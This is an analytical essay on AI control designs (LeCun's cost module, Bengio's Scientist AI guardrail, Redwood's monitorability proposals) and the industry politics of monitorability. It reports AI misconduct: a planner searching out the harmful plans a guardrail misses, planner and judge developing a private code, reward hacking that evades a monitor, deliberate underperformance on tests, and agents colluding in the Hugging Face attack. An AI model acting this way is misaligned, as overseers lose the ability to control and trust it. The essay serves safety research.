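Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that this moves the difficulty into the cost module. LeCun's paper includes a fixed component, the Intrinsic Cost, that works roughly like innate human drives such as pain. Somebody has to decide what it contains. "Avoid harming people" is easy to write in English, but the module needs a function that takes the system's internal state and returns the right number, even in situations nobody foresaw.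 Byrnes thinks the design could lead to controllable AI, but only if researchers solve this problem, and he agreed with a reader who suggested that it was basically the whole alignment problem.

LeCun argues more broadly that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which intelligence doesn't produce by itself. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because even without such a drive, a planner with a badly written cost function can find a low-cost plan that its designers would have rejected. A commenter on *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post that defends a changed version of LeCun's design, describes how such a plan could look like a brilliant solution to the AI. The commenter proposes that people and AI systems keep aligning their scientific models of the world, including psychology and ethics, and manage their disagreements as they arise.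 This would reduce surprises, but it requires continuing work and doesn't specify a cost function.

The design can also be hard to oversee despite its readable objective, because the planner may step through many predicted states before it acts, and those states are vectors. If nobody can translate them, the design has high opaque serial depth, like other forms of latent reasoning. An overseer could then read what the system was minimising without knowing how its plan was meant to work.

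### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose giving the most capable component no goals. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without acting in it. They suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on how to build more capable AI safely. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

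The system processes information in this order:

raw text → labelled statements → Predictor → guardrail → an answer, or none

Labelling the data separates facts from claims. If a website says that a drug cures baldness, the data records as fact only that the website said so. "The drug cures baldness" is a separate statement with an unknown truth value, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. An ordinary language model learns to continue the website's text and may pick up the author's aims along with the style. The Predictor is supposed to treat those aims as something to explain.

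Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a footballer who predicts his own team's results. He can be right every time if he predicts defeat and then plays badly. A model trained on a fixed set of past data can't do this, because its predictions can't change the data they are scored against. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked.

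The guardrail uses this ability. Before releasing an answer, ordinary software asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H would be if the system released the answer, and how likely it would be if the system withheld it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the two probabilities as log-odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)

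if Δ ≥ α, withhold the answer; otherwise release it

Q is the Predictor's estimate, c is the context and α is a threshold that the designers choose. A negative Δ counts as zero.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, Δ would be −0.85 − (−4.60), or 3.75, so answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. A threshold of 0.69 would allow the odds to at most double.

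Measuring the change in log-odds (Δ) works well for rare disasters. An answer that raises the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 has a Δ of 2.3, so the guardrail blocks it. But an answer that raises the chance of harm from 50 to 60 per cent has a Δ of only 0.41, so the guardrail allows it, although it adds far more expected harm. Designers would probably want to limit the absolute increase as well.

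Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the effects add, the total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget for the whole deployment.

To supervise another company's agent, the guardrail would judge actions instead of answers. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues have it compute the probability that a proposed action causes harm and compare that with what people are willing to tolerate:

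allow action a only if P(harm | a, context) < threshold

### How strong is the case for the Predictor?

The 2026 paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. It proves this bound:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Some share of the randomly initialised Predictors with about the same training error would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

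Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a major disaster would take many false reassurances that fit together across many questions. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards that pattern. But nobody can compute either number directly, and researchers can't estimate them just by sampling random networks, which almost never reach the low error that a trained Predictor would. The theorem's algebra is correct, but the safety of a real system would depend on these two numbers.

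The paper also leaves out parts of the system a developer would need. It gives requirements for the labelling step but no algorithm that meets them. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes that cause harm, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It acknowledges that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, and says agentic extensions are a current research direction.

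Byrnes's objection to LeCun applies here too, because someone has to define H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H doesn't have to be perfect, because the Predictor has no goal of avoiding H or causing it, and so no incentive to exploit loopholes. It can also consider several interpretations of "harm" and be cautious if the outcome looks bad under any of them. This answers the worry about the Predictor's own motives, but it helps less when the guardrail is checking a planner that does have a goal.

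### When a planner searches for what the guardrail misses

Suppose a planner considers a million plans for making a company more profitable, and 10,000 of them are harmful. A guardrail approves every harmless plan and misses one in 1,000 harmful ones. About 10 harmful plans get through. The chance that the guardrail catches all 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

The planner chooses the approved plan with the highest score, and harmful plans may well score higher because they can use fraud or intimidation. If all 10 of the approved harmful plans score above every harmless one, the planner will choose a harmful plan every time. With the same guardrail error rate, a planner that chose at random from the approved plans would pick a harmful one only about once in 99,000 attempts.

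The errors are unlikely to be random either. Concealing a plan's harm tends to help the plan both succeed and get past the guardrail, so some of the best-scoring harmful plans will also be among the hardest to detect. Bengio and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that a small ambiguity in safety instructions can become a large problem when an AI system uses a lot of computation to plan.

Developers could respond in several ways:

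- They could reduce the guardrail's error rate. At one miss in 10 million, the expected number of harmful plans that get through falls from 10 to 0.001.
- They could limit the search. If the planner considers only 100 plans drawn at random from the same million, about one will be harmful, and the guardrail will miss it once in 1,000 such searches. The company would probably get a less profitable plan.
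- They could add another guardrail. If it also misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the expected number that get past both is 0.01. If it misses half of the plans that the original guardrail missed, perhaps because the two learned from the same data, five get through.

A well-calibrated Predictor should report a high risk for a plan that it doesn't understand. This protects against plans that look strange, but not against a familiar-looking plan that the Predictor confidently misjudges. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That would require training it on a similar scale.

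### Would agents outcompete these designs?

A safe system of tools will do little good if everyone prefers agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AI systems limited to computing answers for people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than those that act on their own. The economic reason is that a company that waits for a person to approve every action will lose to one that doesn't. The other reason is that an agent can learn by trying things, seeing what happens and deciding what to investigate next, while a tool depends on people to choose its data and its questions.

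Events have supported the economic part. By 2025, as Bengio and colleagues observed, the leading AI companies were concentrating on general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies do this because their users want it, and that models tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

The part about learning is more disputable. One reply is that most of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting a fixed body of text, so a large predictor can do most of the intellectual work in a system that also contains agents. Bengio and colleagues say that a Scientist AI could use its probability estimates to design useful experiments, without reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can match an agent at research.

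Drexler's designs don't require him to win this argument. He expects people to build agents as products, and an open agency uses AI systems to carry out plans. Scientist AI doesn't rule agents out either, since one of its main purposes is to supervise them. But each design still has the problem that Gwern identified, because every check takes time and a competitor can save that time by removing the check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user can easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. They think security measures and laws will have to prevent this.

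### Whether the parts stay separate

All of these designs assume that each component keeps its role, but training can change that role even if the system's diagram stays the same. If developers reward a planner whenever a judge approves its plans, the planner will learn to write good plans when that is the easiest way to get approval, and otherwise to write plans that exploit the judge's mistakes. If developers train the planner and the judge together, the two could also develop a private code, much as a concept bottleneck can learn to encode extra information in a value labelled "bone spurs".

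Ward and colleagues' experiment on reward hacking is a small version of this problem. The monitor and the model were separate systems, but a penalty for the cheating that the monitor caught connected them, and it led the model to cheat in a way that the monitor missed.

In principle, the remedy is to keep the judge's verdicts out of the planner's training. Bengio's Predictor follows a version of this rule, since it learns only from fixed data and never from the effects of its answers. In an open agency, developers could use models that have finished training and assign their roles through instructions. Bullock, discussing the open agency model, quotes a passage in favour of this approach. According to the passage, people should divide up the work because problems have a natural structure and because people want legible solutions, and broadly trained models make such roles easier to assign.

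That rule is hard to follow in practice. If a guardrail blocks a third of an agent's plans, the company will want an agent that gets blocked less often. If engineers then retrain the agent on the approved plans, or choose the version with the fewest blocked plans, the guardrail's verdicts have influenced the agent. Korbak and colleagues described the same kind of slow selection when developers fix only the flaws that a monitor finds.

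### What people have built so far

Systems of language-model agents are the closest thing in use to Drexler's open agency. One model divides a task among copies of itself, some of which write code or search for information, while another may review the work. They usually communicate in text, which people can read and store, an advantage that latent messages would remove.

These systems usually lack some of the open agency's other safeguards. The proposer, the critic and the actor are often the same model with different instructions, and people may approve only the goal and the final result. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 collaborated in the attack, which shows that splitting work among many agents doesn't guarantee that they will check one another. The attack doesn't refute Drexler's claim about collusion, which still rests on argument, because that claim concerns systems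 that developers have deliberately made different.

Developers have more evidence about AI systems that judge other AI systems. The monitors that OpenAI tested on GPT-6 Astra performed better or worse than on the previous model, depending on what information they were given. A separate judge can be useful, but its performance changes with the model it monitors, so developers have to measure it again for each one.

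Meta tested a planner of LeCun's type on robot arms in 2025, using a model called V-JEPA 2. The system predicted the results of possible movements and chose those that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. This showed that planning with a learned world model can work on simple tasks such as picking up an object and moving it. It scored movements only by their predicted distance from the goal, so the experiment provides no evidence about guardrail terms for harm to people.

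LawZero has plenty of resources to test its design. In September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, as The Logic reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The experimental work described on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether language models can detect changes to their own activations, and doesn't measure how well a guardrail blocks harm.

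The most useful test would pair a guardrail with a planner and measure the share of harmful plans among the planner's final choices as it searches through 100 plans, then 10,000, then a million. If that share stayed flat, the guardrail would be just as effective against a larger search. If it rose, the planner would be finding harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly accepts, and the test would show roughly how much searching that takes.

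## What readable designs cost and who decides

Sparse weights, removable modules and guardrails all have drawbacks, and competing companies have to decide whether to accept them. Written reasoning at first involved little such trade-off. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024, writing out the steps made the model both better at mathematics and easier to watch. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* quotes Joshua Saxe, who formerly led AI security work at Meta, calling this a "happy coincidence that we want to hang onto". Companies will face a trade-off once a design offers the same ability without the written steps.

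### Turning extra computation into delay

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in September 2025 that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose a readable design needs k times as much computation as its rival to reach the same ability. Its developer catches up once growth has supplied the missing factor:

delay in years = ln k / ln 5

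If k is 1.2, the delay is 0.182 / 1.609 = 0.113 years, or about six weeks. If k is 100, the delay is 2.9 years. The table applies the formula to some of the designs with published values of k.

| Choice | k | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Confining one subject to removable weights | 1.05 to 1.06 | About 2 weeks |
| Ordinary transformer instead of latent feedback, judged by school mathematics | About 2 | About 5 months |
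| SoLU without its normalisation step | 2 to 4 | 5 to 10 months |
| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 | 2.9 to 4.3 years |

The SoLU figures are based on the finding that models performed as if they were 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and on the assumption that a model's size should grow as the square root of its training computation.

The estimate for latent feedback is the least reliable. It comes from comparing two small models with similar GSM8K scores in the full-bandwidth transformer experiments. The ordinary model trained on 1,000 billion tokens. The model with latent feedback trained on 400 billion but used 28 per cent more computation per token, so k is 1,000 / (400 × 1.28), or about 1.95. Using scores on programming tasks instead would give a lower figure.

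A company might accept a delay of a few weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* That is about the delay a 20 per cent penalty would cause. No company that wants to sell a leading model could accept a three-year delay. Anthropic hasn't yet used removable knowledge modules in its production models even though they look cheap, so cost isn't the only obstacle.

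The formula leaves out a lot. A rich company can avoid a small delay by spending 20 per cent more, but it can't spend 100 times more. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the delay for k = 100 would rise to 4.2 years. The penalty may shrink with better software or grow with scale. The formula covers only training, but a design that is expensive to run also costs its developer money on every answer sold. The formula also omits the benefit of engineers finding faults sooner because they can read what the model was doing.

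### Why a company might choose the opaque design anyway

A developer that adopts an opaque design benefits immediately. For instance, Understanding AI points out that looping makes a model cheaper to deploy. Kahn reports that customers already complain about the price of the best models, so a cheaper one would sell.

The loss of oversight affects many people. In an invented example, each of two companies gains 3 points if it adopts the opaque design, but every adoption takes 2 points from both companies because incidents become harder to prevent and investigate.

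| | The other company stays readable | The other company adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay readable | 0 | −2 |
| Adopt | 1 | −1 |

Each company scores one point higher by adopting than by staying readable, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt and score −1, when both could have scored 0 by staying readable. These scores don't include harm to others, such as the owners of computers that an escaped agent breaks into.

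This result depends on the numbers. If adopting by itself lost a company more than 3 points, for instance because its own engineers could no longer supervise training, the company would hold back even without an agreement. Nobody has measured these losses, but OpenAI's leaders evidently take the problem seriously. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki warned against a race into unmonitorability.

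Competition can also push companies towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies become much more interested in that practice once a few recruits have done so. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and companies keep their architectures secret. Under Anthropic's agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, employees are told not to share model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak.

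Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes the same difficulty more generally. The information a company guards most closely may be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

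### Redwood's three requests

An agreement to avoid opaque designs would need some way for companies to check on one another. On 10 September 2026, Redwood Research asked AI companies for three things:

- regular reports, verified by outsiders, on how far their architectures allow models to reason or communicate in vectors
- regular evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, which outside experts could check against the unredacted results and add to with their own experiments
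- a published policy on which architectures could make monitoring much harder, what test results would show that one of them doesn't, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

The requests cover any general-purpose model within a company if the model is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They cover research prototypes too, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in research than after building a product on it. Redwood also wants companies to say roughly what share of their research staff and computing power goes into risky architectures.

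Verifiers could check the company's account without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, and any employee who knew the account was false could tell them so in confidence. The company could also give its model's opaque serial depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated the same way. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, because GPT-4 isn't an open model and he didn't explain how he counted.

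Sheffield and colleagues stress that a company can work out a model's depth before training it. A monitorability test requires a finished model, and by then the company has paid for the training and has a strong reason to release it. A limit on depth could stop a project at the planning stage, though it would miss any loss of readability that comes from training.

Redwood suggests that companies could get another early warning for that case by tracking a model's general ability with and without written reasoning. If the two scores have always risen together, and a new method raises the score with written reasoning by 5 points but the score without it by 15, the method has probably moved some of the reasoning out of the text.

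Redwood proposes stress-testing a model by giving it an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measuring how often it completes the side task without a monitor detecting it. Testers would start with a plain instruction to avoid detection, then try optimised prompts and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is important because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

Redwood accepts that all this would reveal some intellectual property. Calculating depth would cost little. Stress tests would cost more, and the expense would burden smaller developers most. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports a similar complaint from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council. He calls Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. Redwood's threshold would exempt most small developers because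 it covers only models near the frontier.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the 2025 position paper on monitorability before they joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang co-wrote it. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October 2026.

That summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies avoid more opaque designs. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version, which said companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written working from people. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt.

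After The Information reported on Astra's architecture on 1 September, OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. They examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on the messaging app Signal. The dismissals followed a week later.

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

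- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.
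- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability.

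OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and uncovered a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. They also say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company didn't object to Wang's access to the email account in itself.

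The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI retaliated against critics. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private, although he thinks the company's record justifies suspicion. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it. The denial is therefore weak evidence, and so is the timing, which the leak investigation would also explain.

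On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside safety groups, with clear rules for such contacts. They argued that OpenAI and its rivals shouldn't go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as companies rely on it for safety.

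OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, and its research leaders added that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The letter asks OpenAI to stop now, but the company's statement doesn't say whether OpenAI would hold back while its competitors went ahead, which is what matters in the example of the two companies.

### What companies and governments have promised

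OpenAI has gone furthest in letting outsiders test this. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

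Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also put their names to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. A company could follow that recommendation and still choose an opaque design. Google DeepMind's researchers have since contributed the depth measure and the tests on DiffusionGemma, which help outsiders more than a general promise would. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which people always control AI, but that principle is too broad for an engineer to use in deciding how many times a model may loop.

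Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these mentions architecture, though an audit could cover it. OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. This fits the competition argument, and OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

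An agreement among these companies would still leave out many others, including ByteDance and Moonshot AI, whose open models already use loops or recurrent layers.

Official rules address the subject mainly by requiring reports. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies file the monitorability reports that the 2025 paper requested with the EU's AI Office. A regulator could then learn that a new model is harder to monitor, but a duty to report doesn't by itself stop a company from building such a model.

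In the United States, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Axios wrote on 2 December that there were still no new laws and "no real enforcement". A duty to report on architecture might be easiest to add to state laws. But according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a federal bill that Anthropic drafted would have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

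Courts may matter sooner than legislators. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasoned in vectors, a court would have found it harder to work out what they were trying to do and whether the company should have noticed. Legal liability could therefore make a company bear some of the cost of choosing an opaque design, provided that judges don't count missing records in the company's favour.

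### Whether a fragile safeguard is worth paying for

The main argument against giving up efficiency for readability is that chain of thought is too fragile to be a lasting safeguard. If better training will let models do without written reasoning anyway, a company that refuses an efficient architecture loses money and time only to delay the loss of that safeguard. It might do better to spend that money and time on reading activations, limiting what agents can do and monitoring their actions.

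In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported that models reason better without a chain of thought when pretraining makes them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in tests of unreleased models.

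Chain-of-thought monitoring is worth having even if it is temporary. Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should take more care of it because it is fragile. Pachocki's team also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so architecture is one cause of the decline in monitorability that companies can control directly. Alternatives such as reading activations aren't ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

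How long a delay a company should accept depends on how much longer its model's reasoning would stay readable. A five-month delay would be reasonable if it kept the reasoning readable for two more years and researchers used that time to develop something better. It would not be worthwhile if training made the reasoning unreadable within six months anyway. The three researchers' letter is compatible with either outcome, because they ask for restraint only while companies rely on monitorability. Before adopting an opaque architecture, a company would have to show that it could supervise the model in some other way.
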